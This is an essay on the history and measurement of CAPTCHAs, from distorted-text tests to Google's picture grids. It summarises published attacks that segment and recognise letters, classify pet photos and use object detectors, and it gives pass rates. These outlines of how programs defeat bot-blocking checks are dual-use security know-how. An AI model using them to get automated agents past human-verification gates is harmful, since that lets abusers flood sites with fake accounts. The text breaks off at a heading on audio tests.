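# CAPTCHAs, ARC puzzles and which gaps between human and machine ability last

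## What a CAPTCHA tests and when it counts as broken

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades. Most people pass it, and its designers expect current programs to fail it. Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep automated programs ("bots") out of services such as email registration while letting people in. In 2000, a group at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name, which stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The most familiar kind shows a distorted word and asks the visitor to type it.

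Sites wanted such tests because a program can repeat an action far faster than any person. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times. Students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000 (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004, *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*). Free email providers had a more serious problem, with bots opening thousands of accounts a minute.

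The "Turing test" in the name refers to the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way to decide whether a machine can think. A human judge puts typed questions to a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. In a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer. Von Ahn and colleagues call this an automated Turing test. They avoid the popular label "reverse Turing test" because other writers had used it for a game in which both players pretend to be a computer.

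A program can mark a test it cannot pass because it starts from the answer. It picks a word at random, draws it, distorts the drawing, and compares whatever the visitor types with the word it picked. Distorting an image takes a simple calculation, but undoing the distortion may be beyond any known program. Many hard problems are unsuitable for a CAPTCHA because a program has to be able to produce fresh examples together with their solutions.

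CAPTCHAs also have a different purpose from Turing's game, because they filter out programs rather than measure progress in artificial intelligence. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks begun by the AI researcher François Chollet, also uses tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Each task has a new rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples or by trial. Chollet's purpose was closer to Turing's, since ARC-AGI measures how far AI is from general intelligence.

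### How the idea arose

In 1996 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed in *Verification of a human in the loop* that a web service should give each visitor a problem that people find easy and that the best known programs get wrong a non-negligible fraction of the time. His note circulated unpublished. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formally defined the idea in their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA*. In it they credit Naor with the crucial notions but add that he offered neither a working test nor a definition.

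A working test appeared in 1997 at AltaVista, a search engine owned by Digital Equipment Corporation. Anyone could submit a page address for AltaVista to index, and some site owners wrote programs that submitted addresses in bulk to push their pages up the rankings. Lillibridge, Abadi, Bharat and Broder described their remedy in a patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, filed in April 1998. The server generates a string of random characters, distorts it, lays it over a confusing background such as a maze, and accepts the request only if the visitor types the original string in time. The inventors thought that eight characters and a five-minute limit would defeat guessing without annoying people. The company had used a cruder test for an election poll in 1996, when voters had to click an American flag that appeared at a random place on the screen before giving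 an opinion.

The Carnegie Mellon group came to the problem separately, after Udi Manber, chief scientist of Yahoo, told computer scientists at the university in September 2000 about bots that joined Yahoo's chat rooms and pointed people to advertising sites. The cryptographer Manuel Blum and his students Luis von Ahn and John Langford listed the requirements for a remedy, and *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) reproduces the list. A machine should generate and grade the challenges. The challenges should be quick for people to solve, and virtually all people should pass while virtually all programs fail. The test should resist attack for many years, even if its designers publish the algorithm.

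Their first text puzzle, Gimpy, showed seven distorted, overlapping words and asked for three of them. Robinson (2002) reported in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* that Manber feared it would put off people trying to register, so Yahoo adopted EZ-Gimpy, which has a single word on a noisy background. Another puzzle, Bongo, showed two groups of drawings and asked the visitor to find the feature that separated them (such as thick or thin lines) and place a new drawing in the right group. By the time of Robinson's article, Harry Foundalis, a researcher at Indiana University, had worked on the underlying pattern problem for years and written a program that solved it quickly.

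### The 2003 definition

Cryptographers usually establish a code's security by making an assumption, for instance that nobody can factor a 1,024-bit number in reasonable time, and proving that anyone who breaks the code must have overturned it. Von Ahn and colleagues applied this method to CAPTCHAs, replacing factoring with an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence. They noted that they could not prove outright that no program can pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes.

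A test is "(α, β)-human executable" if at least a share α of the population passes it with a probability greater than β. If α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, at least nine people in ten must each have a better than 80% chance of passing. Only an experiment can establish this, and the figures depend on who takes part. For example, colour-blind people may do badly on a test that requires telling colours apart.

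"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. For reading distorted words, these would be the possible images, how often each one turns up, and the word it shows. Some people must be able to solve the problem, however long they take. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. With δ = 0.5 and τ = 10 seconds, it would have to read at least half of the images it is given, spending no more than ten seconds on any of them. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find. Whether a problem counts as hard therefore depends on the programs and expert opinion of the time.

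A third number, η, sets a threshold for a program's pass rate. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and any program that passes it with probability above η can serve as a component of a (δ, τ) solution to some hard AI problem. If η = 0.1, a program could pass 9 times in 100 without yielding such a solution, but one that passes 15 times in 100 could be used to solve a problem that experts had thought out of reach.

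How much the link delivers varies with the design. If the visitor simply has to name what a distorted image shows, passing the test and solving the problem are the same thing, and η equals δ. In another design, called MATCHA, the visitor sees one image beside a distorted copy of either the same image or a different one and has to say whether they match. A correct "match" passes, a wrong answer fails, and a correct "no match" leads to another round. To turn a matching program into a program that identifies distorted images, one feeds it the distorted image alongside every image in the collection and picks at random among those it reports as matches. If the collection holds N images, von Ahn and colleagues prove that the resulting program is right with probability at least

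η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With 1,000 images, a matching program that passes 99.9% of the time can be turned into an identifier that is right at least a third of the time. If the program passes 99% of the time, the guarantee drops to about 5%. A program that always answers "match" passes 50% of the time, which guarantees only 0.05%, less than the 0.1% from guessing at random. So a program can pass this test fairly often without its author having learned much about images.

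The definition also assumes that attackers know everything about the test except the random choices made in each round, which is what "public" means in the name. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine a test that draws paragraphs from a large secret book, mixes them with machine-written ones and asks which make sense. This test might well have separated people from the programs of 2003, but it does not qualify as a CAPTCHA because anyone who got hold of the book could beat it with no advance in AI.

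Repeating a test can in principle widen any gap between people and programs. If the best program passes one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred. People make mistakes too, so a site would do better to require passes in a majority of rounds. If people pass each round 90% of the time and the program 10%, requiring two passes in three rounds lets people succeed 97.2% of the time and the program 2.8%. Requiring three passes in five rounds changes this to 99.1% and 0.9%. But visitors then face five puzzles instead of one, and few sites can ask that of them.

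### The win-win argument

From this definition von Ahn and colleagues drew the claim that made CAPTCHAs attractive to AI researchers as well as to websites. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A CAPTCHA rests on a precisely stated AI problem that people can solve and current programs cannot.
2. Whoever has a program that passes more often than η allows can use it to solve that problem.
3. A solution to the problem is useful in its own right.
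4. Either some program passes more often than η, or none does.
5. If none does, websites have a way to tell people from programs.
6. If one does, then by steps 2 and 3 somebody has solved a useful AI problem.
7. So there is a gain in either case.

The argument differs from ordinary cryptography at step 3. A fast way to factor large numbers would be useful mainly for breaking codes, whereas better reading and listening programs have many uses besides breaking CAPTCHAs. Nick Hopper, one of the 2003 paper's four authors, mentioned scanning the whole Library of Congress and building hearing aids that filter out background noise.

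Nobody in the group expected the first step to stay true. Blum told Robinson that he expected computers to solve every one of the underlying problems, as they had mastered chess, and that he did not believe there was anything intellectual that people can do and computers cannot. This matters less for a CAPTCHA than for an encrypted letter, which may have to stay secret for decades. A CAPTCHA only has to hold while the visitor is answering it, and a site can switch to a new problem once the old one is solved.

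Step 2 was already the weak point in 2003. By then, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, computer vision researchers at Berkeley, had written a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as progress in text recognition, but conceded there was no proof that a program able to pass that test could also read text distorted in other ways.

### When a CAPTCHA counts as broken

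Under the formal definition, a CAPTCHA is broken when a program's success rate exceeds η. For a website, it is broken when programs pass it often enough to make automated abuse worthwhile, which can happen at success rates far below human accuracy.

The usual design targets of the mid-2000s come from *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, a 2005 paper by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues at Microsoft ("human interaction proof" was then a common name for a CAPTCHA). People should succeed about 90% of the time, and scripts no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers warned that a test people pass 90% of the time and machines 1% of the time may not be good enough, because a program loses almost nothing when it fails.

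For example, suppose a program makes 1,000 attempts a minute, a modest rate compared with the thousands of accounts a minute that bots were opening, and the site does nothing to slow it down. The program makes 1.44 million attempts a day. If it passes one time in 100, it opens 14,400 accounts. If it passes one time in 10,000, it opens 144, roughly what a person could manage by hand, since Manber estimated that someone could solve hundreds in a day.

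Chellapilla and colleagues also used the comparison with human labour to work out the most a CAPTCHA could do, which was to deny abusers any method cheaper than paying people to type the answers. They calculated that a CAPTCHA at sign-up adds at most about 0.002 cents to the cost of each message a spammer later sends from the account. The lowest estimate of what a spam message costs or earns was 0.0025 cents, and many spammers earned five to ten times that. Abusers could therefore afford to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, and this later grew into an industry.

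Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought a limit of one in 10,000 too ambitious, because random guesses can succeed that often. They called a scheme broken when a program reached a precision of 1%, meaning that 1% of the answers it submitted were right. They measured this on at least 1,000 CAPTCHAs that the program had not seen before, so that one easy image could not decide the result. A program that looks at 1,000 images, answers the 100 it finds clearest and gets 20 right has a precision of 20%, though it has solved only 2% of the images. Precision matters to an abuser when a site limits the number of attempts from each internet address. According to *CAPTCHAs* (2010), by Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues, the developers of reCAPTCHA, a widely used service, set the limit at 5%. Baecher and colleagues themselves thought the limit should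 depend on what the test protects, because spam on a blog does less harm than a bot that gets into someone's email.

| Source of the limit | Highest tolerable pass rate for programs | Attempts per pass at that rate | Passes a day at 1,000 attempts a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and colleagues | 0.01% | 10,000 | 144 |
| Bursztein and colleagues | 1% | 100 | 14,400 |
| reCAPTCHA's developers | 5% | 20 | 72,000 |

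The strictest and loosest of these limits differ by a factor of 500, so a report that a scheme "has been broken" means little unless it gives the pass rate.

How well a CAPTCHA protects a site also depends on more than how hard it is for programs to solve. AltaVista's filter was built only to stop off-the-shelf text recognition software, and Malik judged it the easiest to break of those he examined. Even so, Andrei Broder, one of its inventors, told Baird and Popat that it had cut bulk submissions by over 95%, presumably because few abusers thought a search ranking worth the trouble of writing a dedicated program. At Yahoo, abuse of accounts kept growing after the CAPTCHA arrived. Manber could not tell whether programs were solving it or getting around it, but he believed that at least some of the companies involved had people working at it for hours a day.

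Measuring what machines can do also requires the capability gap, which is the difference between typical human and best machine scores on the same task under stated conditions. If people pass a CAPTCHA 90% of the time and the best program passes 1% of the time, the gap is 89 percentage points, but the CAPTCHA is still broken by the 2005 standard. EZ-Gimpy is an extreme case. As Chellapilla and colleagues point out, it drew its words from a list of about 561, so a program that ignored the image and typed a word from the list at random would be right about once in 561 attempts, a success rate nearly eighteen times their ceiling.

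## Distorted text, 1997 to 2014

Designers could stop programs from guessing EZ-Gimpy's answers by using random letters instead of words from a short list. They relied on distortion to stop programs from reading the letters. Most CAPTCHAs showed text for about fifteen years, although researchers had proposed dozens of alternatives, such as counting the objects in a picture or identifying words in a recording.

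Chellapilla and colleagues listed the advantages of distorted text. People practise reading from childhood and need little instruction, each character has its own key, and Western letters and digits work in most countries. Eight keystrokes allow more than a trillion answers, and a desktop computer of the time could draw over 300 eight-character puzzles a second. Designers also thought they knew what machines could do, because text recognition was a well-studied field and they could confirm that the best commercial software failed on their images.

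That check was weaker than it looked, because vendors had built the software to read clean scans of printed pages, and its accuracy fell quickly when letters were warped or cluttered. Its failure was a poor guide to how well a program trained on the CAPTCHA's own distortions would do.

### Gimpy, EZ-Gimpy and shape matching

Gimpy showed ten words overlaid in pairs, with some repeated, so there were about seven different words. The words came from a list of 411, somewhat shorter than EZ-Gimpy's list.

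Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), attacked both with a method for recognising objects by their outlines. Their program finds the edges in an image and samples points along them. For each point, it records how the other edge points lie around it, using compartments like those of a dartboard, small near the centre and larger further out. This record, called a shape context, changes little when a letter bends or stretches, because the parts of the letter keep roughly the same positions relative to one another.

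The program works in two stages, because comparing every point with every stored shape in full detail would take too long. It first compares a few dozen points with about 2,600 stored records from clean letters, and each good match counts as a vote for one letter at one place. It then bends the stored shape of each of the few remaining candidates to fit the image, and measures how good the fit is and how much bending it took.

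Mori and Malik tried two ways of identifying words from shapes. One program found likely letters, linked neighbouring letters into strings and kept only the strings on EZ-Gimpy's word list. It read 158 of 191 test images correctly (83%). The other looked for whole words from the start and read 176 correctly (92%).

Whole words mattered more in Gimpy. Overlapping words damaged the letters so badly that even a person could hardly identify a single letter on its own. But the first or last two letters of a word were often still clear, and only a few words on the list shared any given pair. The program used these pairs to narrow the list to about 20 candidates, and then to four. For each of the four, it removed the edges that matched it from the image and searched what was left for the word underneath.

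This program found at least one correct word in 92% of the Gimpy images, at least two in 75%, and the required three in 33%. The 33% comes from 8 of 24 images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 53%, and any rate in that range is high enough to break the CAPTCHA.

The attack fits von Ahn and colleagues' win-win argument well in one respect. Mori and Malik, in *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, describe their algorithms as general-purpose, and the same ideas had been used to match handwritten digits, recognise three-dimensional objects and find people in images. But both programs relied on a short list of possible answers, which someone reading an ordinary page does not have.

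### Finding letters and naming them

The next attack came from researchers who wanted to understand machine learning better. Software had read clean printed text almost perfectly for ten years but still read joined-up handwriting badly. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), Chellapilla and Simard asked whether the two problems were fundamentally different. They studied CAPTCHAs because designers had chosen these tasks expecting machines to fail them.

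They divided reading a CAPTCHA into segmentation, which means finding where each character is, in the right order, and recognition, which means naming a character once its position is known. For each of six schemes in use on the web, they wrote a short program for segmentation and trained a neural network for recognition. A neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples by adjusting many numerical weights. They labelled 2,500 images of each scheme by hand and kept 500 of them to test segmentation and 200 to test recognition.

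To pass, a program has to segment the image correctly and then name every character. If s is the share of images it segments correctly, r its accuracy on a single character and n the number of characters, and if its mistakes on different characters are independent, then

pass rate = s × rⁿ.

The program segmented 88.8% of images from the email service Mailblocks and recognized 95.9% of the separated characters. Mailblocks used seven characters per image, so the pass rate is 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2%. Google's characters were so close together that they often touched, and the program segmented only 10.2% of those images. It recognized 89.3% of the separated characters, and a Google puzzle had 6.5 characters on average, so the pass rate is 0.102 × 0.893^6.5, or 4.9%. Perfect recognition would have raised the Google pass rate only to 10.2%, while perfect segmentation would have raised it to about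 48%.

The table applies the formula to all six schemes and separates the two kinds of failure.

| Scheme | Accuracy per character | Average length | Failed at segmentation | Segmented but misread | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register.com | 87.1% | 5 | 4.6% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Mailblocks | 95.9% | 7 | 11.2% | 22.6% | 66.2% |
| Yahoo, second version | 95.2% | 5 | 41.6% | 12.7% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 90.3% | 4.8 | 43.8% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
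| Ticketmaster | 82.3% | 6.23 | 83.4% | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| Google | 89.3% | 6.5 | 89.8% | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most errors came from segmentation. This is true of four of the six schemes, including the two hardest, but on Mailblocks and Register.com the program failed more puzzles by misreading characters. Segmentation still accounted for almost all of the difference in difficulty between weak and strong schemes, because accuracy per character varied only between 82% and 96%. The program's EZ-Gimpy result was far below Mori and Malik's 92%, at least partly because Chellapilla and Simard chose not to use the word list.

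They gave reasons why finding letters should be harder than naming them. A program that does not know where the letters are has to try recognition at many places in the image. Most of these places contain only a piece of a letter, a join between two letters, or clutter, and these non-letters vary too much for any set of training examples to cover. The program therefore reports letters that are not there and has to choose among the candidates. If it finds 20 candidates in an eight-character puzzle, a random choice of eight has a 1 in 125,970 chance of being right.

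### People against networks on single letters

In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Microsoft researchers Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) gave people and networks the same task to find out whether people still had any advantage at recognition. They ran seven experiments, each with one kind of distortion or clutter at levels from mild to nearly unreadable. The human readers were 44 employees of a large software company, all with normal or corrected vision. They saw each character alone in a box, so they didn't have to segment the text, and they worked at their own pace. In each experiment, the network was trained on 90,000 characters and tested on 10,000 new ones.

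The network did as well as the people or better in all seven experiments. When fine ripples distorted the strokes, both were nearly perfect at the mildest level. At the third of four levels, people did poorly, while the network still named more than 99.5% of the characters. It named over 96% at the fourth. With thin lines drawn across the letters, the network stayed above 95% at every density, while people's accuracy dropped quickly once the lines became dense. Neither could reliably read letters crossed by thick lines of the same colour, because the lines covered most of each letter.

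The network had one advantage in the comparison, because it had practised on 90,000 examples of the distortions used in the test and the people had not practised at all. The result is therefore evidence that a network trained on one kind of distorted letter can read it better than an untrained person, but it does not establish that the network read as flexibly as a person. This hardly mattered to a designer, because an attacker could train a network in the same way. Chellapilla and colleagues advised designers to stop relying on recognition for security and to make the letters hard to find.

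### Arcs, lines and crowded letters

Microsoft's new design for Hotmail scattered arcs among eight letters and digits. Some arcs were as thick as letter strokes, so that a program would mistake them for characters. Chellapilla and colleagues tested two such designs on 38 people, whose accuracy was above 91% on one and above 89% on the other. They took this as a sign that people are far better than computers at segmentation.

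However, the experiment measured accuracy on individual characters, not whole puzzles. If a person reads each character correctly 91% of the time and the errors are independent, that person gets all eight right only 47% of the time. The real pass rate was probably higher, since mistakes tend to cluster in the least legible images, but the experiment was not good evidence that people would pass nine times in ten.

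In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), Yan and El Ahmad tested the version Microsoft used in the summer of 2007. They studied 100 images and wrote a program that relied on regularities in how Microsoft drew them. The stray arcs tended to contain fewer dark pixels than the characters, to lie near the border and to have no closed loops. Each image had eight characters, so the program could work out which of the remaining shapes held more than one and divide these evenly. On 500 other images, it separated the characters correctly 92% of the time, taking about 80 milliseconds per image.

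They estimated the pass rate without building the recogniser. Using a rate of 95% per character from Microsoft's own research, they calculated 0.92 × 0.95⁸, or 61%. Microsoft's target was 0.01%. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the pass rate would have been about 600 times the target.

A variant of the program segmented 77% of the images in a Yahoo scheme that joined letters with slanting lines. Google's scheme, which crowded the letters together, was the most resistant, with 12% of images segmented and an estimated 8.7% pass rate for the attack. Google and Yahoo both changed their schemes, and Yahoo's new one also crowded its letters. Yan and El Ahmad could still segment about a third of Yahoo's new images, because the width of the text revealed the number of letters.

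These programs made little or no progress on the general problem of separating objects in a cluttered scene. An earlier attack by the same group was even simpler. It counted the pixels in each separated letter, and it broke several schemes that resisted the best commercial text-recognition software, with almost 100% success. The win-win argument failed here because attackers beat the CAPTCHAs without solving the underlying AI problem.

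Crowding was the most promising defence left, but it also made puzzles harder for people. When letters touch, "cl" can look like "d" and "rn" like "m". Yan and El Ahmad found such ambiguities in 6% of Google's puzzles in 2007 and about 10% of puzzles in Yahoo's new scheme.

### Words that scanning software had misread

reCAPTCHA, one of the most widely used text CAPTCHAs, took its words from scanned books. Libraries use text-recognition software to make scans of old books searchable, but the software fails on words where the ink has faded or the type is damaged. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues proposed giving these words to the people who were already solving CAPTCHAs.

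The system had no stored answer for a word that software had failed to read, so it could not check a visitor's reading directly. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore showed each unread word beside one the system already knew, with both distorted. A visitor who typed the known word correctly passed, and the system treated their reading of the unknown word as correct too, according to *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021), a survey of twenty years of CAPTCHAs.

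The scheme is an unusually direct case of adversarial selection, the practice of choosing test items because current machines fail them. The scanning software of the day had already failed on every unknown word before any visitor saw it, so the words were hard for those programs but not necessarily for later ones. Each answer also provided a labelled example of a word that software had misread, and a better program could learn from such data.

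### Fifteen schemes in 2011

In 2011 Bursztein and colleagues tested a single tool, Decaptcha, on fifteen CAPTCHA schemes from popular websites. They collected 11,000 images from each site and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them. Decaptcha broke thirteen of the schemes, seven of them without any new algorithm.

| Main defence | Share of submitted answers that were right |
|---|---|
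| Confusing background | Captcha.net 73%, NIH 72%, Blizzard 70%, Authorize 66%, Reddit 42%, Skyrock 2% |
| Lines across the text | Slashdot 35%, Digg 20%, CNN 16% |
| Crowded or overlapping letters | Megaupload 93%, eBay 43%, Baidu 5%, Google 0%, reCAPTCHA 0% |
| Not classified | Wikipedia 25% |

The tool had both its best and its worst results on crowded text, so crowding alone was not enough. eBay's characters touched, but every puzzle contained six digits of nearly equal width, so the tool could guess where to cut. Baidu tilted its characters heavily and drew lines through them, but always used four. Google's puzzles had no predictable number or width of characters, and Bursztein and colleagues concluded that the only option left was to recognise letters without separating them first. Their choice of recogniser hardly affected the results.

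Some of the holdouts were harder for people than others. In an earlier study by the same group, people solved 72% to 75% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles, which was an optimistic estimate, and 89% to 98% of those from Authorize, Baidu, Blizzard and eBay. So reCAPTCHA had a capability gap of more than 70 percentage points, but people failed about one attempt in four.

### Reading without separating the letters

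Three years later, *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) used the same approach to measurement and reported a different result. Its program segments the text and recognises the characters together, so segmentation no longer has to succeed first. The program marks every plausible place to cut the text, uses a recogniser to score how closely each resulting piece resembles a known character, and chooses the string whose pieces have the best combined score. A wrong cut usually leaves pieces that don't resemble any character, so trying to recognise the letters helps to locate them. Chellapilla and Simard had sketched a similar procedure in 2004 but had no results for it.

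During training, if the program misread one piece between two it had read correctly, a person looked at the piece and decided whether the program had cut it wrongly or misnamed it. These cases were few enough for the research team to handle them all.

Using the same settings for every scheme and well under 1,000 training images for each, the program solved 55% of Baidu's 2013 puzzles, 51% of eBay's, 51% of CNN's, 28% of Wikipedia's and 5% of Yahoo's. It solved 22.7% of the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA and 22.3% of the 2013 version. (The figure in the paper's abstract, 33.34%, does not match its table of results.) Another group's program, tailored to the 2011 reCAPTCHA, solved 40.4% of that version but could not solve CNN's scheme.

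Bursztein and colleagues also tested whether crowding letters together could stop a program while leaving the puzzles readable to people. People on the same online marketplace solved 2,000 six-letter puzzles at each of eight spacings, from no overlap to an overlap of seven pixels, and the program tried the same spacings. Human and machine accuracy fell together. Letters crowded enough to bring the program close to 0% would have brought people below 20%. People might have done somewhat better with more time, since the team discarded answers that took longer than 15 seconds, but few websites could have expected users to spend longer than that.

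In reading, people stayed ahead of machines longest at separating letters that touch. Networks matched people at naming single letters by 2005, and Yan and El Ahmad's program found letters among decoy arcs in 2007. In 2011, touching letters of unpredictable number and width still defeated a tool that broke thirteen other schemes. A durable gap, in the strict sense, stays large while the test remains the same. This one does not qualify, because Google, Yahoo and Microsoft kept altering their puzzles.

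Humans lost their lead in reading distorted text when researchers stopped separating the letters before reading them and trained much larger networks on much more data. A Google network that read house numbers in street photographs without first cutting them into digits reached 99.8% accuracy on the hardest kind of reCAPTCHA text. Guerar and colleagues recount that Google announced the figure in 2014 and moved to a CAPTCHA that judges visitors by their behaviour.

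The 99.8% and the earlier human range of 72% to 75% come from different sets of puzzles, so they can be compared only roughly. But Bursztein and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, also reported that their own experiments with deep neural networks (networks with many layers) suggested a substantial advantage over people on some reCAPTCHA data. By then, a site that required near-perfect reading would have let the machine in and turned many people away.

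This reversed the order in the win-win argument, because the useful machine came first and the ability to solve the puzzles followed from it.

Bursztein and colleagues saw dramatic gains with large-scale training sets, but people can read a word in an odd typeface without such training. One could therefore argue that people still learned faster than machines after losing their advantage in accuracy.

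The Recursive Cortical Network, which the company Vicarious published in 2017, weakens that argument for letters. Its designers based part of its structure on research into how the brain sees, and it solved text CAPTCHAs after training on few examples. In *SoK*, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2020) reviewed 51 papers on automatic solvers and named this approach as one of the three most effective, along with the method of learning from corrections that Bursztein and colleagues had used and a technique in which networks learn to produce artificial images.

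The Recursive Cortical Network's success is evidence that a program can learn to read crowded letters without millions of examples if its designers build in suitable assumptions about shape and vision. Those assumptions replaced some of the training data that other networks needed, but a program that has them for letters may have nothing comparable for other tasks. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos also trained classifiers using machine learning alone and found that these were not sufficient to solve text CAPTCHAs. By 2020, general methods could read distorted text only when given a lot of data or a lot of knowledge about the problem. Many websites had meanwhile replaced the letters with grids of photographs.

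## Pictures and sounds, 2007 to 2024

Designers turned to photographs because programs of the mid-2000s were far worse at recognizing what a picture showed than at recognizing letters, while even a small child could pick out the cats in a set of photographs. However, although programs could generate distorted words together with their answers, none could yet make a convincing new photograph of a cat, so people had to collect and label the pictures.

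### Cats, dogs and twelve pictures in a row

*Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) described a CAPTCHA that showed visitors twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. The Microsoft researchers got the pictures from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for homeless animals, which had three million that people had already labelled. In exchange for the photographs, the researchers put an "adopt me" link under each one. People solved the CAPTCHA 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds.

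Asirra's security depended on the size of its picture collection. Douceur told The Spokesman-Review that with only 15 or so pictures, someone could spend a weekend putting them all in a database. Even with millions of pictures, Asirra did not meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, because anyone who obtained Petfinder's labels could have passed with no advance in AI.

Elson and colleagues expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, barring a major advance in machine vision. Random guessing gets all twelve pictures right once in 4,096 attempts on average, so they presumably allowed for extra rules against repeated guessing. They estimated that an attack using machine vision alone would succeed 0.2% of the time.

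In March 2008, Golle presented a program that told Asirra's cats from its dogs 82.7% of the time (*Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*). He trained support-vector machines, which learn a boundary between two labelled groups, on the photographs' colours and textures. If a program gets each picture right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it gets all twelve right with probability p¹².

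| Accuracy per picture | Chance of getting all twelve right |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin tosses) | 0.02% |
| 60% (implied by the designers' 0.2%) | 0.2% |
| 68% | 1% |
| 82.7% (Golle's program) | 10% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99.97% (implied by people's 99.6%) | 99.6% |

Golle put the pass rate for the whole challenge at 10.3%. Raising accuracy per picture from 60% to about 83% had increased the pass rate almost fiftyfold. The program needed only 68% accuracy per picture to meet the 1% standard for breaking the CAPTCHA.

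A longer challenge would have helped for a while. Golle's program would have passed less than 1% of the time with 25 pictures and less than 0.01% with 49. People would still have passed the 49-picture version about 98% of the time, but at the same pace it would have taken them up to two minutes. A program that classified 95% of pictures correctly would have passed that version 8% of the time.

Elson and colleagues had also proposed two rules for widening the gap between people and programs. One gave partial credit for a near miss. Golle recommended against this rule in the later version of his paper. Partial credit would have helped his program, which would make exactly one mistake in about 26% of challenges, more than twice as often as it would make none. The other rule limited attempts, and he thought it allowed sites to keep using Asirra with a reasonable balance of security and convenience.

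The attack was weak evidence of progress in machine vision. Colour and texture were enough to separate two kinds of animal most of the time, and using them does not require a general ability to recognise objects.

### Google's picture grids

Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2 in 2014 and shut down the distorted-text version in 2018. In v2, visitors tick a box marked "I'm not a robot", and Google shows them a picture puzzle only if their browser and past behaviour leave it unsure whether they are human. In the early puzzles, visitors saw a sample picture, usually with a hint such as "wine", and chose the matching pictures from nine others.

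In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis tried to solve these puzzles using public image-labelling services, which return words describing a picture. Their program picked the pictures whose labels best matched Google's hint. It solved 70.78% of 2,235 live puzzles, taking about 19 seconds for each.

Part of that success came from the way Google ran the test. Google accepted an answer that included one wrong picture along with all the right ones. On 700 saved puzzles, the best labelling service would have passed about 61% under this rule, but it chose exactly the right pictures in only 40%. Google also reused pictures, so the researchers labelled 3,000 of them by hand for the program to look up, much as Douceur had feared for a small collection. The puzzles also covered few subjects, with ten kinds of content (mostly food) accounting for over 91% of them.

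The same method solved 83.5% of 200 puzzles from Facebook. Facebook's pictures were available at higher resolution, and its wrong options had nothing to do with the right ones, whereas Google might surround a glass of wine with pictures of other food and drink.

Sivakorn and colleagues also sent the 700 saved puzzles to a service that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs. The workers solved 321 of them (46%, although the paper prints 44.3%) and ran out of time on 88. These results are weak evidence of what an unhurried person could do, but hiring such workers was an abuser's alternative to using a program. A version of the program that used no online services solved about 42% at almost no cost.

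Google changed its puzzles after the researchers reported their findings. By the 2020s it was using three kinds:

- a three-by-three grid of separate photographs, from which the visitor picks all those that show, for example, stairs;
- a three-by-three grid in which a new photograph replaces each one the visitor clicks, until no matches remain;
- one photograph cut into sixteen squares, of which the visitor selects every square that contains, for example, part of a motorcycle.

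In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer attacked all three with YOLO, a family of fast object-detection networks. They trained one network on about 14,000 labelled pictures of the 13 kinds of object that Google used. It named the object correctly 82.4% of the time, almost the same accuracy as Golle's program, which only had to choose between two kinds. For the sixteen-square puzzles they used an existing network that could recognise nine of the 13 kinds, and their program skipped puzzles about the other four.

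The program passed in all 100 runs of one experiment, and Plesner and colleagues reported that it solved 100% of the CAPTCHAs, against 68% to 71% in earlier work. The two figures measure different things, because Sivakorn and colleagues counted single puzzles, while the 100% means that the program always passed eventually, however many puzzles Google gave it. In that experiment it worked through an average of 19 puzzles before each pass. The number of puzzles depended heavily on how Google assessed the visitor, and using a browser with a real person's history cut the average from 8.4 to 2.7.

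Plesner and colleagues then had a person solve CAPTCHAs under the same conditions. The program needed an average of 2.71 puzzles per pass and the person 3.50, with a median of two for both. They concluded that people and bots did not differ significantly in the number of puzzles they had to solve (p = 0.11), since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine.

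The result is good evidence that the grids held the program back no more than this person, but it does not show that the two were equal. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the program needing 0.2 more puzzles than the person to needing 1.7 fewer. Only one person took part. Google also gave that person mostly grids with replacement pictures and gave the program mostly the other two kinds, so their tests were not quite the same.

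### Recordings for people who cannot see the pictures

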